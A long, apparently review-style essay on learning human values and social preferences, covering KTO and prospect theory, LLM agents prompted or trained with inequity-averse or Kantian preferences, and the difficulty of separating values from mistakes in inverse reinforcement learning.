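The reference point has changed the most. In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory it is what a person expected, but in KTO it is a distance between two models, shared by everyone whose feedback is in the same batch. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that people judge an answer against all the answers the model might have given. They also compare their rough estimate of the reference point to people's habit of judging by whatever comes to mind easily. But KTO collects no information about what any rater expected. If one user rejected an adequate answer because she had hoped for a brilliant one, and another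 rejected an answer because it was dangerous, KTO would treat the two rejections alike.

Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that a value function for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different" from one for how people judge text. Liu and colleagues consider it impractical to measure people's biases over so many possible answers.

### Human biases or a well-shaped loss?

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that training methods work well partly because they reflect human biases. They define a class of "human-aware losses", which includes KTO and DPO, and compare two methods in the class with two outside it. The methods in the class did at least as well at every model size, and significantly better from 13 billion parameters upwards. The definition requires only a reference point and a value function that never decreases as the reward rises, so a loss function can qualify without loss aversion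 or diminishing sensitivity. The comparison therefore can't show that either helps.

In experiments with KTO's curve, removing the flattening on the loss side lowered the maths score from 53.5 to 42.5 percent and the reasoning score from 52.6 to 43.2 percent, close to DPO's 40.0 and 44.1. Removing the reference point lowered each score by only about 4 points. The flattening therefore seems to account for most of KTO's advantage over DPO in that experiment. Prospect theory predicts this flattening, but so does a simpler explanation based on labelling errors.

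Suppose someone mistakenly labels a good answer as bad, and the model already considers that answer very likely. The strength of KTO's correction is proportional to σ(*z*) × (1 − σ(*z*)), where *z* = β(*r* − *z*₀). This is 0.25 at the reference point but only 0.0066 at *z* = 5, so the mistaken label has almost no effect. DPO's correction for a pair whose label contradicts the model's ranking by the same margin is 0.993, close to its maximum of 1, so the mistaken label has a strong effect. Labelling mistakes are common, and *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) estimates that more than 20 percent of the labels in a preference dataset may be wrong.

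*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) recommends curves similar to KTO's only to protect against incorrect labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may also ignore correct labels that are hard to learn.

KTO's ability to learn from single answers does not require a psychological explanation either. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, prove that an ordinary loss for classifying answers as good or bad is always larger than the DPO loss on the corresponding pairs, so reducing the first also limits the second. In their tests on one dataset, KTO improved the model only about half as much as DPO. Plain classification also fell short of DPO, but it improved considerably when they measured rewards from the midpoint between the average good answer and the average bad one.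 This midpoint works like a reference point, but they chose it to bring the two losses closer together, not to represent anyone's expectations.

The evidence favours the loss's shape and the data format as the explanation for KTO's advantage. The largest reported advantage was on maths problems, where the model was trained on synthetic feedback and tested on questions with known answers. Human biases could have affected that result only indirectly, for example if the synthetic ratings imitated them.

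Treating unusual labels as errors is risky when people really disagree. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer answer A and the rest prefer answer B. DPO stops when the difference in implied rewards matches the 60–40 split. KTO with equal weights has no such stopping point and keeps making A more likely relative to B. Ethayarajh and colleagues present this as an advantage, because DPO can leave the minority's answer more likely. With the usual β of 0.1, however, that happens only if the starting model was at least 58 times as likely to give B as A.

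*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* acknowledges that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness. Doing so is also a problem for context-aware value learning. If a majority of experts prefer a technical explanation and a minority of beginners prefer a simple one, the right answer depends on who is asking. Unless the prompt reveals who that is, KTO will push the model towards giving everyone the technical explanation.

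## Language-model agents given social preferences

KTO uses prospect theory to shape a training objective, without describing a preference to the model. A developer can instead describe one in the prompt, for example by telling the model to act as someone who dislikes unequal payoffs, or can train the model on choices that a utility function implies. Some researchers build such agents to predict human behaviour, and can check the predictions against what people do. Other researchers want to control how an AI agent itself treats others, which requires the chosen preferences to keep guiding its behaviour in situations outside its training.

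### Putting a theory into a prompt

Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, address the problem that many prompts can reproduce the same data. Suppose people in a 20-dollar dictator game give between 6 and 9 dollars. An agent instructed to pick random numbers from 6 to 9 would match them, and so might one instructed to be self-interested but fair. Only the second instruction makes sense in a 5-dollar game. Manning and Horton therefore base their prompts on an economic theory, tune them on some games and test them on others.

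They tuned one set of prompts on six of Charness and Rabin's games, in which one person chooses between two divisions of money. Without further instructions, GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, picked the option labelled "Right" in nearly every game, whereas people were usually more divided. On average, the share of agents choosing an option differed from the share of people choosing it by 0.42.

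Manning and Horton then gave the agents levels from 1 to 10 for efficiency, self-interest and inequity aversion. Each simulated population had three agents with different levels, and a search algorithm tried 20 such populations. In the best one, the three agents had these levels:

| Agent | Efficiency | Self-interest | Inequity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 3 |
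| Third | 1 | 10 | 2 |

With the levels fixed, they tested the agents on 20 of Charness and Rabin's two-stage games, where player A can let player B decide, and on eight new three-player games. The last column below gives the error from predicting a 50–50 split in every game, calculated from the human choices that Manning and Horton reprint.

| Games | GPT-4o without levels | GPT-4o with fitted levels | Always predicting 50–50 |
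|---|---|---|---|
| Six games used for fitting | 0.42 | 0.20 | – |
| Two-stage games, player A | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Two-stage games, player B | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| New three-player games | 0.259 | 0.206 | – |

The improvement for player A looks large mainly because GPT-4o without levels did so badly. For that player, the fitted agents did only slightly better than the 50–50 rule. For player B they did much better than the rule, so the levels helped predict which games would divide people.

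In the three-player games, 494 online participants made choices such as whether to take $1 and give the other two players 75 cents each, or take 50 cents and give the others $1 each. The fitted levels reduced the error by about a fifth. People were fairly evenly divided in seven of the games and unanimous in the eighth. The 50–50 rule would have had a lower error than the agents if the shares in those seven games were, on average, within 16 percentage points of half, which seems likely.

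Manning and Horton also repeated the whole procedure with irrelevant traits: fondness for the television show *New Girl*, passion for taxidermy and swimming ability. In the original six games, no combination they tried matched people better than GPT-4o without levels, and the error in the three-player games was 0.264. The content of the prompt therefore matters, but irrelevant traits are a weak baseline, and beating them doesn't show that these three motives work better than other plausible ones, such as reciprocity.

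Manning and Horton's largest test concerned strategic reasoning instead of social preferences. It used games in which two players each choose a number, receive that many points and can earn a bonus that depends on both numbers. They fitted a mix of agents, prompted to think different numbers of steps ahead, to fewer than 200 people's choices in one such game. They then used this mix to predict the choices of 4,249 people in 1,490 games drawn at random from a family of 883,320. On average, the mix gave people's actual choices 1.54 times the probability that GPT-4o gave them without the prompts and 1.38 times the probability that Nash equilibrium did, but only 1.22 times the probability of a uniform guess. GPT-4o without the prompts and Nash equilibrium therefore both did worse than guessing at random.

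Random sampling means this result should hold for the whole family of games. Most evidence about prompted agents comes from a few games that researchers picked themselves, so it gives no such assurance. Nobody has yet run a test of this kind on social preferences.

### Three traits and ten game roles

Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, describe each person with a short list of trait levels, which they call a type vector. A prompt might give an agent altruism of 2 out of 5 and risk aversion of 4 out of 5. The researchers considered five traits (altruism, fairness, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust) and used GPT-4.1 to turn each profile into choices. They compared those choices with 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people in ten game roles, including dictator, ultimatum responder and contributor to a public good. Most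 of the human decisions were made in classrooms, often without payment.

Jackson and colleagues first looked for the mix of profiles that best matched the distribution of choices in each role. Risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust were enough for a close match in most roles. Adding altruism and fairness helped little, except for ultimatum proposers. But three traits with five levels each give 125 profiles, and they fitted a new mix for every role, so a close match is not a demanding test.

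Fairness still seems to matter, since it was the best single trait for reproducing the choices of dictators and ultimatum responders. A few broad traits can reproduce the spread of choices across ten roles without being the reasons for those choices.

Matching individuals was harder, because one profile had to fit everything a person did. For 448 of the 1,734 people who had played at least five roles, even the closest profile's choices differed from the person's by more than 10 percent of the available range on average. Irrelevant traits, such as a preference for the colour orange, improved the match, unlike in Manning and Horton's experiment, because changing any trait makes the agent's choices vary a little and the researchers then pick the closest profile for each person. With two or more traits, however, economic traits matched people better than irrelevant traits or the "Big Five" personality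 traits that psychologists use.

In the test most relevant to value learning, Jackson and colleagues left out one game at a time. They chose each person's profile using at least four other games, then used it to predict that person's choice in the left-out game. For comparison, they trained gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning algorithm, on how other people had played the left-out game.

| Prediction | Error relative to the trained algorithm |
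|---|---|
| Profile from the person's other games | 1.11 |
| Choice of a randomly drawn person | 1.43 |
| Uniform random guess | 1.73 |

The error is only 11 percent above that of an algorithm trained on the game itself, but this figure is somewhat optimistic because it uses whichever number of traits worked best for each game. A randomly drawn person's choice is also a weak comparison, since that person's quirks add to the error. Guessing the median choice every time is usually much better. If choices followed a bell curve, the median's error would be the random draw's error divided by √2, or about 1.01 on the table's scale.

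Real choices in these games are more clustered than a bell curve, so 1.01 is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that the trained algorithm may have learned little about individuals beyond what most people do. The profiles may likewise have predicted typical behaviour in an unfamiliar game rather than differences between people. That would be useful when nobody has played the game before, but it would not solve the problem of predicting one person's choices across games. Blanco and colleagues found that a person's weights from one game predicted her choices in other games poorly.

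### What the language model supplies

An economist applying a formula to a new game has to work out what each term means there. When a social preference is described in words instead, the language model does this work by interpreting both the description and the rules of the game. This is the main advantage of the approach, but it also hides part of the theory inside the model.

In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, each envy weight implies an exact threshold for rejecting an offer, but when a prompt gives an agent an inequity aversion of "7 out of 10", the threshold depends on the language model's choices. The first agent in Manning and Horton's fitted population has the highest possible levels of both self-interest and inequity aversion, and the prompt doesn't specify how to trade one off against the other. The prompt doesn't mention reciprocity either, so if the agents treated a player A who had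 hurt them differently from one who had helped them, that difference must have come from GPT-4o.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that changing "altruism" from 3 to 4 may alter several things in the model at once. They found that most traits affected choices smoothly and in the expected direction, and that the effects of single traits were similar in four newer models (correlations of 0.83 to 0.88 with GPT-4.1). These results are reassuring about the direction of the effects, but they don't show that a given level of a trait produces the same choice in every model.

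Models also differ in how they behave without instructions about preferences. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) reports that some models, including o3-mini, acted selfishly by default but became more altruistic when agents could post messages about social norms. Others, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, put the common good first even when doing so reduced their own payoff. The choice of model therefore sets some of the assumptions about human motives.

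Liang describes evidence that language models' choices are less varied than people's. In economic games, people's choices tend to form several peaks, which suggests several kinds of player, while a model's choices usually form only one. Training models to be honest and helpful after they have learned from human text can also push their choices away from people's. Fitted profiles can restore some of the variety, but only in ways the model associates with the traits in the prompt.

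The language model's training data may also have included descriptions of the experiments. Charness and Rabin published their results in 2002, and the games that Jackson and colleagues used are among the best known in economics. GPT-4o was clearly not reproducing Charness and Rabin's numbers, or its error without levels would have been far below 0.42. But a prompt that mentions inequity aversion may still lead the model to use what it learned from papers about these games.

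Manning and Horton know of no earlier published experiment with the payoffs in their three-player games, so those games are the cleanest test of social preferences. They also produced the smallest improvement. This may be because the model could not rely on remembered results, but the number of players and the participants changed as well. Jackson and colleagues say they do not claim that their left-out games were absent from the model's training data.

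### Envy and guilt as rewards

Researchers gave artificial agents social preferences before language models could play these games. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes and colleagues (2018) added terms for envy and guilt to the rewards of reinforcement learners. They wanted the agents to cooperate, whether or not people would act the same way.

The agents earned rewards at different moments, so comparing them at a single moment would show little about who was ahead. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) gives the solution, a running total in which older rewards fade:

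*eₜ* = γλ × *eₜ₋₁* + *rₜ*

Here *rₜ* is the agent's latest reward and γλ is less than 1. Each agent receives its own reward minus Fehr–Schmidt penalties based on the gaps between its running total and each other agent's.

Guilt worked best in a public-good game where agents had to clean up waste for everyone's benefit. In groups of five guilty agents, two learned to clean consistently, but this required enough guilty agents in the population. Envy worked better when agents could overuse a shared resource, and a few envious agents were enough because they punished those who took too much. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty, guilt no longer helped. It therefore seems to have helped largely by giving agents an immediate reason to avoid choices whose harmful effects came later.

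*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) still uses these agents as a baseline. Their main practical weakness is that each agent must observe every other agent's rewards, a requirement that *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* tries to remove.

### Training language models to be selfish or Kantian

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, applied the same idea to language models. They first measured how GPT-4o plays sequential prisoner's dilemmas. It cooperated as first mover 97 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for people in an experiment by Van Leeuwen and Alger, and its choices hardly changed when the payoffs did. Describing selfish or moral preferences in the prompt did not make its choices follow the incentives.

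They therefore trained two versions of GPT-4o on choices calculated from utility functions. The selfish version's function is its expected payoff. The other version's function adds a Kantian term with weight κ:

U = (1 − κ) × (expected payoff) + κ × (payoff if the other player used the same strategy)

Lu and colleagues set κ to 0.5. In one of their examples, mutual cooperation gives each player 81 and mutual defection gives each 38, while a lone defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 34. Each player is equally likely to move first or second. The calculations assume that 33 percent of other players cooperate when they move first, 28 percent cooperate after the first mover cooperates, and 11 percent cooperate after the first mover defects.

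| Strategy | Expected payoff | Payoff if both players use it | Kantian utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first, always defect second | 51.2 | 62 | 56.6 |
| Cooperate first, repay cooperation second | 49.7 | 81 | 65.3 |

The selfish agent should pick the first strategy and the Kantian agent the second. Each version learned from 400 such problems, all sequential prisoner's dilemmas, with written-out reasoning. Lu and colleagues mostly chose payoffs for which altruism or inequity aversion would lead to a different answer, so that the examples pointed to one utility function.

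They then tested both versions on new prisoner's dilemmas and on two games absent from the training examples:

| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Selfish version | Kantian version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first mover | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Repays cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Returns money in the trust game | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Accepts an unequal ultimatum offer | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

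In the prisoner's dilemma, training changed the second mover's choice almost exactly as intended. But the selfish version always cooperated as first mover, even when defecting would have been more profitable given its own stated expectations. Lu and colleagues suspect that it learned this from the training examples, in many of which cooperating was the best first move.

The selfish version behaved much less selfishly in the other games. In the trust game, it returned money more than half the time, although doing so always reduced its payoff. In the most unequal version of the ultimatum game, it always rejected the offer, which left it with 10 points instead of the 15 it would have received by accepting. Neither choice is consistent with a utility function that contains only the agent's own payoff.

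Lu and colleagues also fitted a utility function with envy, guilt and the Kantian weight κ to all the choices. The Kantian version had a κ of 0.41, not far from the 0.5 in its training examples. But its guilt weight was 0.44, although the examples assumed no guilt. GPT-4o's guilt weight before training was 0.61, so training seems to have only partly replaced the old preferences. The selfish version's guilt weight was 0.22, close to the 0.24 for people.

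### Moral dilemmas and prices

Lu and colleagues used a survey about self-driving cars to test whether the preferences carried over to other kinds of decision. They asked the agent to imagine riding with a family member or a coworker in a car that must either sacrifice its passengers or kill 20 pedestrians, and then to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it would be to buy a car that always saves the most lives. The selfish version's average rating was 20 with a family member and 87.5 with a coworker. The Kantian version's averages were 66 and 67.

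Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that the selfish version responds to personal stakes while the Kantian version treats everyone alike. However, the agent is itself a passenger in both cases, so a selfish agent should want a car that protects passengers. The selfish version rated such a car 0 with a family member and about 1 with a coworker. Its utility function also gives no weight to relatives. Training may explain little of the Kantian version's consistency, since GPT-4o's ratings before training were similar (66 and 71).

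In another test, two agents repeatedly set prices for competing products. Prices would be 1.47 if both firms competed in a single round and 1.93 if one owner controlled both. One prompt stressed long-run profit, and the other pointed out that undercutting a rival increases sales. The table gives the average price when two copies of the same agent competed:

| Agents | Prompt about long-run profit | Prompt about undercutting |
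|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Selfish version | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Kantian version | 1.64 | 1.44 |

Lu and colleagues suggest that training of this kind could reduce collusion between pricing algorithms, and they describe the Kantian version's low prices as consistent with its preferences. But the utility function used to train it includes only its own payoff and what it would earn if its rival did the same, not the benefit of low prices to customers. A firm with these preferences has a reason to charge more, because both firms would earn more if both charged the higher price. With this experiment's demand function and a κ of 0.5, two such firms would settle on a price of about 1.71 in a single round, well above the selfish price of 1.47.

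According to the formula, the Kantian version should therefore have charged more than the selfish one, but it charged less under both prompts. Each prompt had only three runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance. If the pattern is real, training on moral reasoning in one game probably made GPT-4o act more like its general idea of a moral agent.

### Preferences that do not motivate

Other researchers infer a utility function from a language model's choices and then test whether it predicts anything else. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 1,000 people from one country or 60 giant pandas. They fitted a utility function to each model's choices in four domains. These functions predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices, so the models ranked outcomes consistently,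 at least when asked to choose between them.

Zhou and Ackerman then gave the models four writing tasks: essays, grant abstracts, translations from Chinese and reports on technical incidents. In each prompt, they told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won a competition. Each prompt had two versions, one with an outcome the model had ranked highly and one with an outcome it had ranked low. Other language models judged the two texts without being told which outcome each was written for.

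| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Direct appeal to make an effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause instead of no stated cause | 40.5% |

The result for preferred outcomes was indistinguishable from chance overall (95 percent interval 48.7 to 53.6) and not significantly above chance for any combination of model and task. The appeal for effort worked in 25 of 28 combinations, so the models could write better and the judges could notice the improvement. Neither larger differences in utility nor letting the models reason before writing an essay helped.

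Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices between outcomes are not evidence of desires that motivate a model elsewhere. Their results support this well for the preferences and tasks they tested. But some consequences did affect the models' writing, which was worse when the cause was harmful. The models may have learned to avoid helping with obvious harm without learning to try harder for outcomes they rank highly. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models, and they cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their donation advice and their refusals.

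Writing quality is also an indirect measure of a preference. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tests preferences more directly. The researchers used models' answers to direct questions to estimate how much weight the models gave to their own payoff, a partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. They then predicted the models' choices in the final round of several games, where no later rounds could influence the decision. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would take for themselves. For partners' payoffs and the environment, the size and direction of the error depended on the game and the model.

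## Separating values from mistakes in context-dependent choices

Envy, reciprocity, group loyalty and loss aversion all change what people choose. Each could be something a person cares about or a mistake she would rather avoid. A model can predict her choices without distinguishing between the two, but a value learner that acts on her behalf has to treat each influence as one or the other to decide which choices to help her make.

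### Why turn down four pounds?

Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game rejects 4 pounds out of 20. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, accepting is worth 4 − 12α to her, where α is her envy weight, so any α above one third explains the rejection. She might instead feel no envy but want to punish a proposer who treated her badly. Or she might care only about her own money and have made a mistake. A selfish responder would make this mistake about 12 percent of the time under the logit rule with *k* = 0.5.

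Suppose an automated agent will answer the next offer of 4 pounds for her. The right answer depends on the explanation and on whether a person or a random device makes the offer.

| Why she rejected | Proposer offers £4 | Random device offers £4 |
|---|---|---|
| Envy weight above 1/3 | reject | reject |
| Wish to punish unkindness | reject | accept |
| Selfish, but made a mistake | accept | accept |

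More observations help somewhat. If she rejects nine such offers out of ten, random slips are a poor explanation. If she accepts the same split from a device, envy can't be the main reason. But mistakes can also be systematic. In everyday life, refusing a bad offer can earn a better one later, so she may refuse out of habit even in a game she will play only once. This habit could produce the same choices as a wish to punish, including accepting the device's offers.

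Comparison tasks can rule out some explanations. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* describes experiments in which children accepted or rejected unequal allocations, with or without a partner. Children of all ages rejected some allocations that gave them the smaller share even when they had no partner, so envy of another child can't explain all of these rejections. They rejected more when a partner was present, which suggests that social comparison also influenced their choices. Children aged eight and nine also rejected some allocations that gave them the larger share, but only when they had a partner.

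### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of behavioural data can separate values from errors without further assumptions. They divide whatever produces a person's choices into two parts. The reward function *R* represents what she wants, and the planner *p* turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases. If π is her policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, any pair with *p*(*R*) = π explains her behaviour.

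Every possible reward function belongs to such a pair, because a planner can ignore *R* and output π. The responder could love money, hate money or care about nothing, and some planner would still make her reject 4 pounds. The learner in this argument already knows her whole policy, including how she would respond to a random device, so watching her longer would not help.

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and find that three absurd explanations are about as short as any:

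- She wants nothing, and her planner is just a list of her actions.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in every situation, and she plans perfectly.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and she always picks the worst action.

Each of these needs only her policy and a few extra lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter, because every one has to reproduce the policy. A sensible explanation is probably longer, since it must also specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are longer but do not prove it.

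They do prove that reversing both the reward and the planner hardly changes the length of an explanation. A person who wants money and pursues it sensibly is therefore about as simple as one who wants to be poor and gets everything wrong. (These results assume a programming language that can express such reversals briefly.)

### Assumptions that could separate them

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

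One such assumption is that we know what people want in certain simple tasks. Someone who chooses alone between 10 pounds and 8 pounds presumably wants the 10. A learner could estimate her error rate from how often she takes the 8, then use that estimate to judge her rejections in the ultimatum game. This works only if she makes mistakes in a similar way in both tasks.

Another approach is to examine how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think her cards are better than his. Or she may want Bob to win because she is attracted to him, and infer from his confident play that he has the better hand. She calls either way, but her reasoning relies on her cards in the first case and on his behaviour in the second. Similarly, a responder who checks what else the proposer could have offered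 is probably judging his kindness, while one who only compares the two payoffs is more likely to be envious. To apply this to people, researchers would have to know what their brain processes represent.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and attention. This would restrict the errors a learner considers, since many biases could be sensible shortcuts. Armstrong and Mindermann think the idea could work in theory but would be extremely difficult to apply.

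*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person whose average loss from bad decisions shrinks towards zero as she practises. Even then, her behaviour generally reveals only which action she prefers in each situation. A value learner could discover that she prefers to reject an offer of 4 pounds, but not how much the rejection matters to her. To learn that, it would need an assumption about how she chooses among worse actions, such as the logit rule.

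### What a wrong model does to inferred values

Any assumption about how people choose may be wrong. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares learners that correctly model a simulated person's bias with learners that apply the logit rule to everyone. Using the wrong model harmed learning far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a small reward nearby because she cannot see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes she can see both infers that the distant reward is not much better.

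Small errors in the learner's model of human behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. They construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close as you like to the model but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The construction changes her behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

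They also prove a more encouraging result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that KTO also uses. Halving it halves the limit on the squared error. The result requires the logarithm of every action's probability to curve downwards, by at least an amount *c*, as any of the reward's parameters changes. The Fehr–Schmidt model does not satisfy this condition as stated, because a responder's chance of rejecting 4 pounds does not depend on her guilt weight, so its logarithm does not curve as that weight changes. A version of the result that averaged over a varied set of choices might still apply.

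In Hong and colleagues' simulations, the error in the learned reward fell steadily as the learner's model came closer to the simulated person's behaviour. They found the same pattern with data from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. However, each experiment estimated only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. In the test with human data, the researchers also improved the learner's model by adding a growing share of a program that imitated those same players, so every step brought it closer to the truth. A developer who replaces a model of selfish people with a model of envious people may not get closer to the truth if the real motive is reciprocity.

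Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because rewards that are numerically close, such as 0.01 and −0.01, can lead to opposite actions. They use a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank all possible policies in the same order. By this measure, an arbitrarily small error about how much a person discounts the future can lead to an inferred reward function nearly unrelated to the true one.

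For example, suppose each day's delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.90 for her, but the learner assumes 0.91. The learner might wrongly conclude that she gains 1,000 units today from visiting a certain place and loses 1,098.9 tomorrow. At a discount factor of 0.91, the gain and loss cancel out, so her behaviour gives no evidence against this conclusion. At her true factor of 0.90, tomorrow's loss is equivalent to only 989 units today, so the inferred reward makes each visit look worth 11 units, which could outweigh everything she really cares about.

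Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors about how actions affect the world. But their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), showed that assuming the wrong noise level does no such harm, because the inferred reward still ranks policies correctly.

These worst-case results show that a badly wrong reward function can fit the data, not that a learner will choose it. A learner that considers only a few reward functions can avoid some of these errors, provided the true one is among them. A social-preference formula narrows the choice in this way because it leaves only a few weights to estimate. But Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues, who found that a wrong assumption about which options a person had can be catastrophic. Learning social preferences is especially vulnerable to this error, since adding the option to take a dollar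 changes how many dictators give.

### Learning the biases as well

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried not to assume a particular bias in advance. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. A learner that assumed the wrong bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

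They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people planned routes across small grids, then looked for the rewards that would make the network reproduce each person's plan. The table shows the share of the maximum reward a system would obtain by acting on the inferred rewards, averaged over 12 kinds of simulated people.

| Assumption about how people plan | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
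| They plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| They follow the logit rule | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks where the rewards are known | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from near-perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learned, with neither of these starting points | 2.6% |

The last row fits Armstrong and Mindermann's result, since learning from behaviour was almost useless without a sensible starting point. With such a starting point, learning the biases worked better on average than assuming a fixed model.

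But the neural network introduced errors of its own. When the simulated people planned perfectly, it obtained 86 or 87 percent of the maximum reward, compared with 98 percent for an exact model of perfect planning. But the exact model was much more fragile, and obtained only 9 percent when people followed the logit rule.

Shah and colleagues also assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, which they call a strong assumption. It would be risky for social and economic choices. In an experiment by Campos-Mercade and colleagues, for example, people's loss aversion in lotteries was almost unrelated to their loss aversion at work.

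### Removing the effects of context

One way to decide which influences to honour is preference purification, which treats the effects of context as errors and looks for stable preferences underneath. It tries to reconstruct what a person would choose with full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control. The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this approach in 2016.

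Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, apply a version of it to reward models. They assume that raters have true preferences which biases sometimes hide. For each comparison, a language model estimates the probability *D* that the rater's choice reflects a bias, and the comparison receives the weight

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s* × (*t* − *D*)))

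where *t* is a threshold and *s* determines how sharply the weight falls. With *t* = 0.5 and *s* = 10, a comparison with a 20 percent chance of bias gets a weight of 0.95, and one with an 80 percent chance gets 0.05. The weight takes the place of *k* in the logit rule, so training treats suspicious choices as almost random.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on simulated ratings, three quarters of which favoured the biased answer. A language model trained with these weights gave the unbiased answer 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 42.4 percent before training and 1.8 percent after training with equal weights for all ratings.

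However, their questions had right answers. In one classic example, most people think a woman is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist activist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. There is no comparable right answer about whether to reject an ultimatum offer. The method also helped only with biases that the judging model could recognise, and if that model classified envy or gratitude as a bias, the method could remove it just as effectively.

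Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running experiments have shown that people are less rational. This does not settle harder cases, such as people's greater sensitivity to losses. Horter and colleagues give this as an example of a bias, whereas Kőszegi and Rabin count the pain of a loss as part of a person's utility.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that there may be no stable preferences underlying context-dependent choices. Someone in a cafeteria may want cake more when it is at the front of the counter. She has not made an error of fact or logic, so correcting her reasoning would not reveal which dessert she "really" prefers. Their objection applies strongly to social preferences. A responder who understands the game perfectly may still want to reject a greedy person's offer and accept the same split from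 a device.

Purification can still be useful. If she misread 14 pounds as 4, correcting the mistake would be uncontroversial. But showing that context changed her choice doesn't, by itself, show that she made a mistake.

### Using only choices that do not conflict

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious method in 2009. They rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

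Suppose the responder rejects anything below 6 pounds from a proposer and anything below 3 pounds from a device. She accepts 8 pounds from either, so the method ranks accepting it above rejecting it. She rejects 2 pounds from either, so rejecting it ranks higher. She accepts 4 pounds from a device but rejects it from a proposer, so the method gives no ranking, and an automated agent would have to ask her.

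This method makes no claim about hidden preferences, but a single mistaken choice can remove a ranking, so it needs some adjustment for noisy choices. Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to discard choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options, which again requires someone to identify mistakes.

The analyst also has to decide what counts as context. If accepting 4 pounds from a greedy proposer and accepting 4 pounds from a device are different options, the responder's choices do not conflict. Under this method, the agent should then reject the proposer's offer and accept the device's, just as it should if she really wanted to punish the proposer. Bernheim and Rangel's ranking therefore cannot show whether reciprocity is a value, because the analyst has already settled that question by choosing how to describe the options.

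### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. In their view, people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and these preferences change over time and conflict across situations. If an assistant helps with many parts of a person's life, it is therefore unclear what satisfying her preferences would mean. Rational choice theory also doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones.

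They propose that AI systems follow norms suited to their social roles, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. For instance, an automated negotiator might have a duty to tell the responder that refusing will cost her 4 pounds and then follow her instructions, without having to decide whether envy is a bias.

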